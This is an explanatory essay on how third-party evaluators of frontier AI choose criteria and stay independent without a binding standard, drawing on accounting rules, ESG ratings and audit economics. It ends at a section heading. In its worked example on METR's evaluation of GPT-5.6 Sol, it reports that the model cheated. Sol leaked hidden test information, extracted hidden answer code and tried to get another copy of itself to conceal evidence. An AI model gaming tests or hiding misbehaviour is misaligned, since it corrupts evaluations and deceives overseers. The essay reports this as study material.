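# The independence and incentives of third-party evaluators where no evaluation standard exists

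## What is missing when an evaluator has no standard

In third-party evaluation, an outside person or body examines an organisation's claims, systems or practices and reports a judgment to people who cannot examine them themselves. Accountants do this for company accounts, and certification bodies do it for aircraft and medical devices. These evaluators work under an *evaluation standard*, meaning criteria or procedures that bind evaluators generally and were not chosen for a single case. Evaluators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, mostly have no such standard. They must choose the criteria for judging a developer as well as apply them, and they often depend on that developer for the access they need. They therefore have much more discretion than an accountant, and the developer has more grounds to dispute their judgment.

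### The parties, and the check that outsiders cannot make

The *audited party* is the organisation whose claims, systems or practices the evaluator examines. In AI, this is usually the developer. Outsiders rely on the evaluator's report: customers, investors, insurers, regulators, and members of the public who would be harmed if a system went wrong.

A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system cannot inspect how the developer trained it or read the developer's internal incident records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that more disclosure would only partly help. Many of the details that bear on safety are confidential for good reason, since a full account of a system's safeguards would help people break them, and the rest takes expertise to interpret. Outsiders also cannot rely on the developer's word, because the developer decides whether its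 own system is too risky to release while competing on speed and market share. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments or hope to, so they have a stake in the conclusion, although the point about confidentiality holds regardless of that stake.

Developers also have reasons to want outside assessment. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says outside assessors can confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supply expertise that the company lacks. A careful developer has trouble proving that it was careful, and a believable outsider can do that for it. But the developer benefits most from a report that is believable and favourable, whereas the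 hospital needs an accurate one.

The people who do this work for AI are few. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent verification, put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. They come in four main kinds:

- Nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies what AI systems can do and how they might go wrong, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology.
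- Companies. Gray Swan (2026) runs private evaluations for AI labs and in December 2026 launched a public tracker of AI hazards. By its own account it pays for the public work itself and keeps full editorial control. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia.
- Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release and found problems that, according to Brundage and colleagues, the developers then fixed.
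- Consultancies, such as Adelard, a British firm that assesses the safety of complex systems, and Accenture, whose AI business Faculty took on work inside the developer Anthropic in September 2026.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still listed an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors among the things that somebody needed to set up.

### What an auditor can point to

Suppose a company sells a two-year support contract on 1 January for $240,000, takes the money up front, and records the whole sum as this year's revenue. US and international accounting rules both require the company to record this kind of revenue as it delivers the service, so only $120,000 belongs to this year and the rest to the next. The company's auditor can point to the rule instead of having to persuade anybody that the higher figure is misleading. If management refuses to correct the figure, and the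 sum is large enough to matter, she reports that the accounts depart from the rule, and an investor who doesn't know her can look up the rule and see what she means.

Without the rule, management can reply that the cash is in the bank, that the customer cannot get it back, and that a competitor books its contracts the same way. These points have some merit. The auditor may still think that the figure overstates the year's revenue, and she may well be right, but she can only argue from her own idea of what revenue should mean, other companies' practices and any policy this company has written for itself. Management can argue back or point out that another firm disagrees with her. An investor who reads her objection cannot easily tell whether the auditor is strict or management is aggressive.

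The revenue rule sets only the criteria for what counts as good enough. The auditor also follows standards of procedure, which govern how she examines the company's accounts. They require evidence before she signs, so she reads the contract and traces the payment instead of taking management's word. Rules on independence determine who may do the audit. For instance, she may not own shares in the company.

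Any one of these can be missing on its own, and each absence causes a different problem. Without common criteria, two evaluators can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts. If they share criteria but no procedures, they may find different facts because one looked harder. And without a rule for who counts as independent, a reader who sees two evaluators disagree cannot rule out that one had a reason to be lenient.

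In AI, a standard would specify how much help with making a pathogen is too much for a model to give, how many days the tests should last, and whether the testers should switch off the model's safeguards. It would also specify whether an evaluator may sell other services to the developer it examines.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

*Independence* is freedom from interests and pressures that would change the evaluator's judgment. An evaluator is independent *in fact* if its judgment is free of them, and independent *in appearance* if outsiders have reason to think it is.

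An evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. An auditor who owns shares in her client may still judge its accounts honestly, even though she doesn't appear independent. An evaluator with no shares, fee or friends at the company appears independent, but may still soften a sentence because it hopes to be invited to test the next model. Because nobody can inspect a state of mind, independence rules in financial audit forbid visible ties without waiting for proof of bias. Selling her shares doesn't make an auditor honest, but it does remove one reason to doubt her.

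Without such a rule, each outsider must decide alone where to draw the line. METR is a useful example because it has disclosed so much. As NPR reported, METR takes no payment from AI companies as such, but it has said that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI lab staff, and some of the people on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These ties don't show that METR has distorted a finding, but readers must decide how much to discount its reports, and disclosing the ties makes METR look worse on paper than an evaluator that disclosed nothing.

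According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about catastrophic risk from AI. These critics presumably suspect that the evaluator will be too alarmed, whereas the usual worry is that it will be too lenient. An evaluator could cut all ties to developers and still not satisfy them.

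Evaluators have tried to set common limits themselves. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter of 18 September about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its signatories hold that frontier AI companies should not own or govern such an evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and that no reward should depend on what it finds. When Anthropic chose Accenture as its first evaluator of this kind, Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies. Because the letter is not binding, Accenture, Anthropic and their critics can each decide for themselves whether that business is "significant". A binding rule would come with a threshold and somebody to apply it.

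### How far frontier AI is from a standard

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) provides some of the best counts of what AI audits leave unspecified. It is a scoping review, a survey of what a body of literature contains. In November 2024, Davis, Martin and Moon searched six databases for audits that looked beyond the AI model to how the whole system fits together and works in its surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents, kept 58, and compared them with what people expect of audits in fields such as aerospace, where an outside auditor with set training follows an established standard.

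Over half of the 58 documents do not state the auditor's role. Most of the audits have no external, independent auditor, and nearly three quarters rely on an internal approach, partly because only insiders have access to the data and the model. The documents describe more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, including robustness, fairness and trust; one document alone lists 18. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues suggest that the lack of enforceable standards probably explains why so many authors leave the auditor's role unspecified.

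This is indirect evidence about frontier AI. Healthcare is the largest field of application in the review, at about a third of the documents, while general-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems together account for under 30%. About two thirds of the documents propose an audit without carrying one out, and a proposal, unlike a signed contract, can stay vague about who does what. Brundage and colleagues described practice at the frontier developers as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, those with more access worked under one-off confidential contracts, and standards were "nascent", though changing fast.

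The most prominent attempt to set common terms for outside evaluation was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In the one-page text, the companies commit to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside check, and a board committee that receives the reports. For the outside check, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

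"As intended" is the closest that sentence comes to a criterion, and on a plain reading it means as the developer intended. A company that designed its monitoring to catch one dangerous request in ten could, in principle, get a clean report on monitoring that catches one in ten. Reuters noted that the signatories did not say how the reviews should work, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* found no single testing method and no common government-appointed auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the Accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check her objection against the text.

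The signatories agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices", and they accepted that law might one day take over the commitments. A one-page statement of principle could reasonably begin that way, but for now it leaves the companies that the evaluators will examine to draft the standards.

OpenAI's programme of November 2026 is an early example of what the Accord permits. OpenAI named four outside assessors and, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported, linked the programme to its commitments under the Accord. Each assessor has a different job:

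- Apollo Research is to judge whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is to assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce is to look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI already performs.
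- Goodfire is to analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

All four may be worth doing, but they do not follow a single standard. The assessors also differ in the time and access they get, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complained. In a statement quoted on 18 November in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI said that there were currently no standards for this kind of embedded evaluation and that it hoped to help establish best practices. That answer is convenient for a company criticized for offering too little, but Desai, who was asking for more, had described much the same gap twelve days earlier.

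Evaluators have plenty of guidance in the meantime. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are nine countries and the European Union, completed its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). UK AISI (2026) described the document as the network's first and as a support for third-party evaluators. The US standards agency NIST has outlined a draft standard for testing AI, but it is a high-level framework that would not prescribe methods, because the methods are changing too quickly. Desai points to a more commercial product from accountants, a joint offering that pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with a certification for AI agents that includes new tests every quarter. That product covers agents, a much narrower subject than the conduct of a frontier developer. Illinois law will require audits,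 but only from 2028.

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions under which they disclose how an evaluation went and what conflicts of interest they had. SecureBio used it to report on its pre-release test of OpenAI's Astra model. According to NPR, OpenAI had agreed to five business days and SecureBio got four, while AEF-1 describes at least 20 as often necessary. This published figure let outsiders see the size of the shortfall, but AEF-1 gave SecureBio no power to demand more time.

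## Choosing criteria when none are prescribed

An evaluator with no prescribed criteria still has to choose some to judge the developer against. Accountants face a smaller version of this problem when a company does something that no accounting rule covers, and they have a written procedure for it. The procedure assumes there are related rules to borrow from, which AI evaluators mostly lack. But they can still use its order of steps and its safeguards against picking whichever criterion gives the convenient answer.

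### The order of sources in accounting

The procedure is in paragraphs 10 to 12 of the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8). Companies in many countries follow the rules of the Board (IASB). The standard's title is new in the 2026 edition, which, as the accountants' institute ICAEW notes, includes amendments that companies need not apply yet.

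If a specific rule covers a transaction, the company applies that rule. If none does, management must develop an accounting policy of its own. Paragraph 10 sets the aim: the resulting information must be relevant to the decisions that readers of the accounts make, and it must be reliable, which includes being neutral, prudent and complete. Management then works down a list of sources:

1. The IASB's rules on similar and related issues.
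2. The IASB's Conceptual Framework, a general statement of what assets, liabilities, income and expenses are and how to measure them.
3. Recent pronouncements of other standard-setters that work from a similar framework, other accounting literature, and accepted industry practice.

Management must consider the first two, in that order. It may consider the third group only where that group doesn't conflict with the first two. Pointing out that all its competitors do the same is therefore one of the weakest arguments a company can offer.

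In January 2019, the committee that interprets these rules considered a company that disputes a tax bill and expects to win, but deposits the disputed sum with the tax authority to avoid penalties. The committee had to decide whether the deposit is an asset. The tax was not an income tax, so the income tax rules did not apply, and the committee found no rule on a similar question. It then turned to the next item on the list, the definition of an asset. The deposit meets that definition because the company will either get the money back or use it to settle the bill, which gives it a right to a future benefit. For how to measure the deposit and present it in the accounts, the committee referred management back to the top of the list, because the rules on monetary assets might well deal with similar issues.

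Accounting sometimes makes an exception to the order of sources. Under the rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Recognition of exploration and evaluation assets* (2024), a company that records exploration costs as an asset need not follow that order, but it must still meet paragraph 10's general aim. This is closer to the position of an AI evaluator, who has an aim to meet but no ranking of the ways to meet it.

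In accounting, management chooses the policy and the auditor checks the choice. Nobody checks an AI evaluator's choice of criteria unless the evaluator sets it out for readers.

### Reasoning from precedent

The first step in the list is to reason from precedent. The accountant finds a settled case, works out which of its features settled it, and asks whether the new case shares them. This keeps her from just announcing what seems fair to her, and lets any reader check her reasoning against the settled case.

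Somebody asked the interpretations committee in 2011 whether a company could borrow only the convenient parts of a rule. The committee answered that management must use its judgement in applying all the aspects of the rule that apply to the issue. A company that copies a rule's generous treatment of gains but leaves out its treatment of losses should therefore expect questions.

The method is much weaker when precedents conflict. Suppose a company bought gold for $10 million as an investment, the gold is now worth $15 million, and no rule covers gold held in this way. Because gold is a physical commodity, management could treat it like goods in a warehouse, which a company carries at what it paid for them, or at less if they have lost value. The gold would then appear in the accounts at $10 million. But the company is holding the gold in the hope that its price will rise, as it might hold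 a building, and the rules let a company carry an investment property at its current value. On that comparison, the gold would appear at $15 million. Both comparisons draw on rules about similar matters, which are at the top of the list, so management can't use the order of sources to choose between them. Management will probably find the comparison that gives the higher value more natural, and researchers have run experiments on how far a client's preference sways auditors in this position.

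In AI, the precedents are earlier evaluations, which are few and uneven. A developer can cite a milder test that a rival's model passed, and a critic can cite a stricter one. The evaluator's own past practice is probably the best precedent. IAS 8 requires a company to treat similar transactions alike, and an evaluator that treats similar models alike at least lets readers compare this year's report with last year's.

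### Testing the criteria themselves

Wherever criteria come from, an evaluator can ask whether they are fit for use. Accountants do this under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial accounts, such as a company's emissions or its internal controls. It comes from the IAASB, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which is a different body from the IASB. The latest amendments, in IAASB (2026), apply to this kind of work when it begins on or after 15 December 2026, and they concern the use of outside experts. The standard has five tests for criteria:

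- Relevance: the criteria lead to information that helps the report's intended readers make decisions.
- Completeness: that information leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different evaluators who use the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the information is free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended readers can understand it.

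The criterion that an AI model must not give meaningful help to somebody making a pathogen is relevant and easy to understand, but it isn't reliable. One evaluator might compare novices who use the model with novices who use a search engine, while another asks biologists to grade the model's answers. They could easily reach opposite verdicts, and each could claim to have applied the criterion correctly. ICAEW suggests a similar check for laws and regulations. If two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under a law, the law is probably too vague to serve as criteria, and somebody has to write down how it applies in the case at hand. Somebody would have to do the same for the White House Accord's phrase "operating as intended".

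Meeting one requirement for criteria can make another harder to meet. A rule that the model must answer fewer than 5% of a fixed set of dangerous questions would give consistent results, but it would miss every danger outside the set. ISAE 3000 leaves the balance between requirements to professional judgement.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) requires an accountant to decide whether the criteria are suitable before she accepts the work. She must also expect the report's readers to be able to see them. If she later finds that the criteria are unsuitable, she has to consider withdrawing, and if she stays, she cannot give a clean report. When only part of the subject has suitable criteria, she can report on that part alone, and may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest.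 An evaluator of AI models could likewise judge a model's hacking ability, for which it has decent tests, and state that it has reached no view on whether the model would deceive its operators.

Under ISAE 3000, an accountant may also presume that *established* criteria are suitable if they are relevant to the intended users' needs and nothing suggests otherwise. Established criteria are those in law or those issued by recognised expert bodies through a transparent process. Criteria written for a single job get no such presumption. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users or the party that engages the evaluator to acknowledge that such criteria suit the users' purposes. In AI, the developer usually engages the evaluator, and the users include the general public. The developer's agreement is much easier to get than the public's, but it is worth less because the developer is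 being evaluated.

### The AI evaluator's options

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a developer's claims and also judge its practices against its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. As long as regulation is thin and best practices are unsettled, an evaluator has roughly four options.

The easiest criteria to defend are those in the developer's own safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. A February 2025 list in METR's *Updates* names eight companies with such policies. METR (2026) applied OpenAI's Preparedness Framework when it judged that the model GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer has little reason to object to criteria it wrote itself, and readers can look them up. But the developer decides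 how demanding the criteria are and may later relax them. A company with an undemanding framework will also get better reports than one with a stricter framework, so readers can't use the reports to compare the two.

An evaluator can instead set its own thresholds. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR asked whether the model posed a risk through two routes that METR itself treats as important: automating AI research, and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. It judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessors. This approach applies the same thresholds to all developers and can cover dangers that a developer's framework leaves out. Brundage and colleagues favour it because an auditor who only validates a company's preselected approach cannot find fault with that approach. However, nobody appointed METR to decide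 how much risk the public should accept, and a developer that dislikes its conclusion can object on those grounds. Another evaluator could also reasonably choose different thresholds.

An evaluator who lacks the authority to set criteria can gain some by drawing an analogy with another industry, since people already accept how regulators test cars and chemicals. But the precedents can conflict, for example over whether to test a model with its safeguards switched on. A crash test uses the car as sold, with its airbags, while a toxicologist assesses what a cleaning product would do to a child who swallowed it, even though the bottle has a child-proof cap. Both practices make sense for their own products. Which one suits an AI model depends on how likely somebody is to get past its safeguards, and neither industry can answer that.

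The most modest option is to ask only whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, as METR has done in reviewing parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Accountants call the equivalent *attestation*, in which another party measures and reports, and the accountant checks the result. The evaluator needs no threshold for acceptable risk and can use evidence that only the developer could have gathered, but it must still decide how strong that evidence has to be. Because the developer has chosen the question, it can also show convincingly that a model passes an undemanding test.

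These options measure different things, and an evaluator can combine them. It can check whether a developer kept the promises in the developer's own framework, and apply its own threshold to judge whether those promises were good enough. Most of the harm comes when a report finds that a developer kept its promises and readers take this to mean that the promises were good enough.

### A worked example: how long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

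METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a single scoring rule. METR wanted to measure the model's *50% time horizon* on a suite of software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

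To find it, METR takes tasks with known or estimated human times, runs the model on them, and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Models generally succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. In simplified form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and b controls how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. For a capable model, the estimate of h depends heavily on the results on long tasks, because they show where the curve drops through one half. If the model succeeds at nearly everything in the suite, the curve never drops that far within the data, and h becomes a guess about tasks longer than any METR has.

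METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, which METR defines as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. It also warned that the prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the evaluator.

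METR then had to decide how to mark these attempts, and it published three answers:

| How METR marks a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

Each rule has something in its favor. Counting cheating as failure seems fair because the task came with limits, and a model that broke them has not shown that it can do the work. But it may have taken a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing in either direction, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, presumably because Sol had cheated on every attempt at them. Counting cheating as success makes some sense for a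 reader who worries about what the model can get done by any means, since finding a hole in a test environment takes skill. It makes little sense as a measure of software work, because a model that steals the answer to a 100-hour task may have done only an hour's work.

A customer who wants software built to specification would presumably prefer the first rule, because stolen answers are no use to her. A regulator trying to avoid an unpleasant surprise might want to see the highest figure. OpenAI's preference would depend on what it wanted to prove. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the 11.3-hour estimate about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. That estimate gives a sales team little to advertise but helps anybody arguing that the model needs no further safeguards. An estimate of 270 hours,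 nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, would have the opposite effects.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The middle figure's interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. The lowest looks more reliable than the other two, but its interval leaves out uncertainty about whether the scoring rule is right and about cheating that METR failed to detect. METR could in principle have closed the loopholes and rerun the tasks, though the model might have found others.

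METR instead considered other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and inferred that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The inference is probably reasonable, but it is weaker than a measurement. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI, the company being audited, and a trend is poor evidence about whether a new model will break it, which is the case people worry about most.

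METR had also chosen to focus much more on what the model could do than on whether it would behave. An evaluator with a criterion such as "the model does not conceal misbehaviour" would have had grounds for an adverse finding, since METR saw overt cheating, and the internal incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR noted this but treated it as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported the incidents. It added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. This argument has merit, but if visible misbehaviour is reassuring and its absence may be alarming, it is hard to say in advance what result would count against the developer, and that should be settled before the next evaluation.

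### How far honest evaluators can differ

METR got three very different numbers from one set of runs. The field of ESG ratings has more evaluators, so it can show what happens when several of them each choose their own criteria. ESG ratings score companies on their environmental and social record and on corporate governance, and investors use them to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six prominent agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014.

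The correlation between two agencies' scores is 1 when the scores move exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation. It averaged 0.54 across pairs of agencies and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99. A company in the top tenth on one agency's scale could be below average on another's.

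Investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas the rated companies pay for credit ratings. An ESG agency therefore has no fee to lose from a company it marks down. The agencies may still be biased in other ways, but they disagree widely even without this familiar reason to suspect bias.

To explain it, Berg and colleagues obtained all 709 indicators behind the six ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and labour practices. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score. Then they used regression to estimate how each agency combined its category scores into a final rating, and could reproduce the agencies' ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%. That let them split the disagreement into three parts:

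- Measurement, 56%. The agencies look at the same thing in different ways. One might judge labour practices by how many staff leave, another by how many labour cases end up in court.
- Scope, 38%. They look at different things. One counts lobbying and another ignores it.
- Weight, 6%. They disagree about how much each thing matters.

Weights account for only a small share of the disagreement, so the agencies could have agreed completely on priorities and still given very different ratings. This is surprising, because people who argue about ethics or safety often assume that they disagree about priorities. The agencies agreed poorly even on some plain facts in public records.

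The split depends on the researchers' choice to treat two indicators as measuring the same thing if they concerned the same attribute. If they had required identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope, because no two agencies would have had an indicator in common. Broad categories have the opposite effect. "Supply chain" covers so much that some of the disagreement counted as measurement may come from agencies looking at different problems. The results held up when the researchers used an outside body's 26 categories and when they used data from 2017. The finding about weights is firmer than the exact division between measurement and scope, which depends on the choice of categories.

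Berg and colleagues also found a *rater effect*. A company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with the same agency in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they controlled for the company and the category. An agency's general impression of a company seems to influence its score in each category, though the way the agency organises its work could have the same result. An AI evaluator who thinks a developer is careful could make the same mistake without being dishonest.

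Evaluating frontier AI is more like rating companies on ESG than rating their credit. Credit raters have a fairly clear outcome to predict, and companies have reported their finances under maturing standards for a century. "Safe enough" has no agreed definition, and developers' safety reporting is new. If the ESG pattern holds, a shared list of AI risks would reduce disagreement between evaluators but leave much of it, because they would still measure each risk differently. Verdicts can be informative even when evaluators disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores are noisy but still contain useful information, especially about stock returns.

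### Safeguards for a choice that nobody prescribed

An evaluator has to choose its criteria, but it can make the choice harder to bias. The first safeguard is to fix the criteria before seeing results. Someone who picks a scoring rule after learning that the options give 11 hours and 270 hours is also picking the result, even if unintentionally. METR was in a fairly good position here because its standard method already counted cheating as failure.

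Fixing criteria early has drawbacks. Models do things that nobody planned for, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust an audit's scope as issues emerge. They also want protection against gaming, since a developer that knows the exact test can prepare the model for it. An evaluator can prevent much of this gaming by publishing the scoring rules in advance while keeping the tasks secret. For surprises, IAS 8 offers a workable approach. It lets a company change an accounting policy voluntarily only if the new one gives reliable and more relevant information, and it normally requires the company to recalculate earlier years as if the new policy had always applied. An evaluator that changes its rule on cheating could likewise rescore older models. The new scores would often reveal whether the change was only a way to help or hurt one developer.

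The second safeguard is to publish the alternatives. Under IAS 8, a company that developed a policy because no rule applied should generally disclose it when the transactions are material, along with the judgements that most affected the figures. An evaluator should also name the rejected criteria that an informed opponent would have used, and explain why it rejected them. Under IAS 8, a company cannot cure an inappropriate policy by disclosing it, and the same is true of an evaluator's criteria.

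The third is to report the verdict under each alternative, and METR's report could have done more here. It gave the time horizon under all three rules, but its conclusion about risk rested on other evidence, and readers cannot tell whether METR would have kept that conclusion had it believed the 270-hour figure. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would fall below that line on METR's standard rule, though the top of the interval reaches it, and above the line on either of the other rules. A report that set this out would show the developer and the public that the facts were not in dispute and that the promise did not specify how to count cheating. The developer could then amend the promise before the next model, when nobody yet knows which wording would favour it.

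## Checking whether the evaluator's interests diverge

Fixing and publishing criteria early makes it harder for an evaluator to lean towards a convenient verdict, but readers still need to know whether it has a reason to lean, and in which direction. Economists have studied this question for financial auditors since the early 1980s. They found that the risk of bias depends on how important the client is to the auditor, whether the client could find a more agreeable auditor, and whether anybody would notice a lenient report. The last two depend heavily on whether there is a standard.

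### What an evaluator loses with a client

*Incumbency value* is the fees, access or standing an evaluator expects to gain from keeping a client, beyond what it could gain elsewhere. An auditor who could immediately replace a client with an equally profitable one gets no incumbency value from that client, and so has no financial reason to fear losing it.

The classic account of where this value comes from is *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981). Her argument, as summarized in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986), starts from a learning curve. An auditor has to learn how a new client's business and records work, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Auditors take this into account when they bid for a new client.

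Suppose a company needs audits for two years. The first audit costs any auditor $150,000, and the second costs the incumbent only $100,000. A newcomer in the second year would have to charge at least $150,000, so the incumbent can charge just under that and make almost $50,000. All the bidders can foresee this profit in the first year, and competition for it pushes the opening bid down to about $100,000, which is $50,000 below cost. Over the two years the winner makes no more than a normal return. But if it finds a problem in the first year's accounts, it still has to keep the client to earn the second year's profit.

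Bidding below cost in this way is called *low balling*. Regulators have worried for decades that an auditor who takes a loss in the first year will go easy on the client to keep the engagement and recover the loss. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, reply that a rational auditor would ignore a loss it has already made. In the example, an auditor who had charged the full $150,000 in the first year would still lose $50,000 if the client left. A ban on low first-year fees would therefore not change the incentive to please the client. But people do sometimes try to recover past losses, so the regulators may be right about auditors' psychology.

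The evidence for low balling is weaker than it used to look. Barua and colleagues surveyed 34 studies published between 2011 and 2018, and 27 found significant discounts in the year a company changed auditor. But most new auditors start partway through the year, and US companies don't have to disclose what they paid the old one, so the new auditor's published fee often covers only part of the year's work. They then examined 46,970 annual observations of companies, including 3,102 first-year audits. Once they corrected for the missing months, the average company paid more in the first year. They also found no link between discounted first audits and poor audit quality.

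This fits poorly with DeAngelo's account of pricing, but it doesn't show that incumbency value is zero. Barua and colleagues mention a later model by Chan in which auditors specialise, face less competition and can earn the later profit without discounting the opening fee. Simunic and Stein raised the more basic objection that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. Either way, outsiders can't work out incumbency value from the opening fee.

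METR charges no fee, so its existing relationship with a developer is valuable for the access and perhaps the standing it brings. The relationship may also be valuable because an evaluator that has spent months learning one developer's internal systems would have to start again at another.

DeAngelo also described an opposing incentive. An auditor who goes easy on one client risks losing the others if somebody finds out. If each client is worth $50,000, an auditor with 200 clients risks nearly $10 million to keep one client, whereas an auditor with two clients risks only $50,000. The value of the other clients acts as a "collateral bond", and DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) likewise treats fee income spread across many clients as key to private incentives for good auditing.

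The argument has a gap, because a firm and its employees can want different things. A partner whose career depends on one big client may be too lenient with it, even when the firm has far more to lose. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms in the world when its work for Enron helped to destroy it in 2002. The argument is even weaker in frontier AI, because there are only a few frontier developers. An evaluator that specialises in them can't have 200 clients, and losing one means losing a large share of its work.

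### How the evaluator and the audited party could share a gain

DeAngelo's auditor worries that a client might leave. *Auditor Independence* (Antle, 1984) considers a closer relationship, in which the auditor may cooperate with the client company's manager. It models the auditor as a self-interested party alongside the manager and the company's owner.

The owner can't watch the manager work, so she hires an auditor to check what he reports. She can't watch the auditor work either, so she has to set pay and penalties that make careful work and an honest report worth the auditor's while. The manager and the auditor also both know things she doesn't, and they can use this against her.

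Suppose, for example, that a false report would earn the manager a bonus of $300,000 and cost the auditor $100,000 in expected penalties. Any payment from the manager to the auditor between those two figures would leave both of them better off, at the owner's expense. In this setting, an auditor is independent if they don't make that kind of deal. The owner can discourage it by raising the expected penalty above $300,000 or by making the bonus depend less on the report. But with a higher penalty, an honest auditor who fears punishment for an innocent mistake will charge more, and with a smaller bonus, the manager has less reason to work hard.

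A developer could reward an evaluator with a consulting contract or an invitation to test the next model instead of a bribe, and neither side would have to mention the report. This is one reason the AI Evaluator Forum's letter covers an evaluator's other business with a developer as well as its fee for the evaluation.

In Antle's model, the owner writes the auditor's contract. In frontier AI, the people in the owner's position are mostly members of the public, who have no contract with the evaluator or the developer. The developer usually negotiates the evaluator's terms, and it is unlikely to insist on heavy penalties for an overly favorable report.

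### When a threat of dismissal has force

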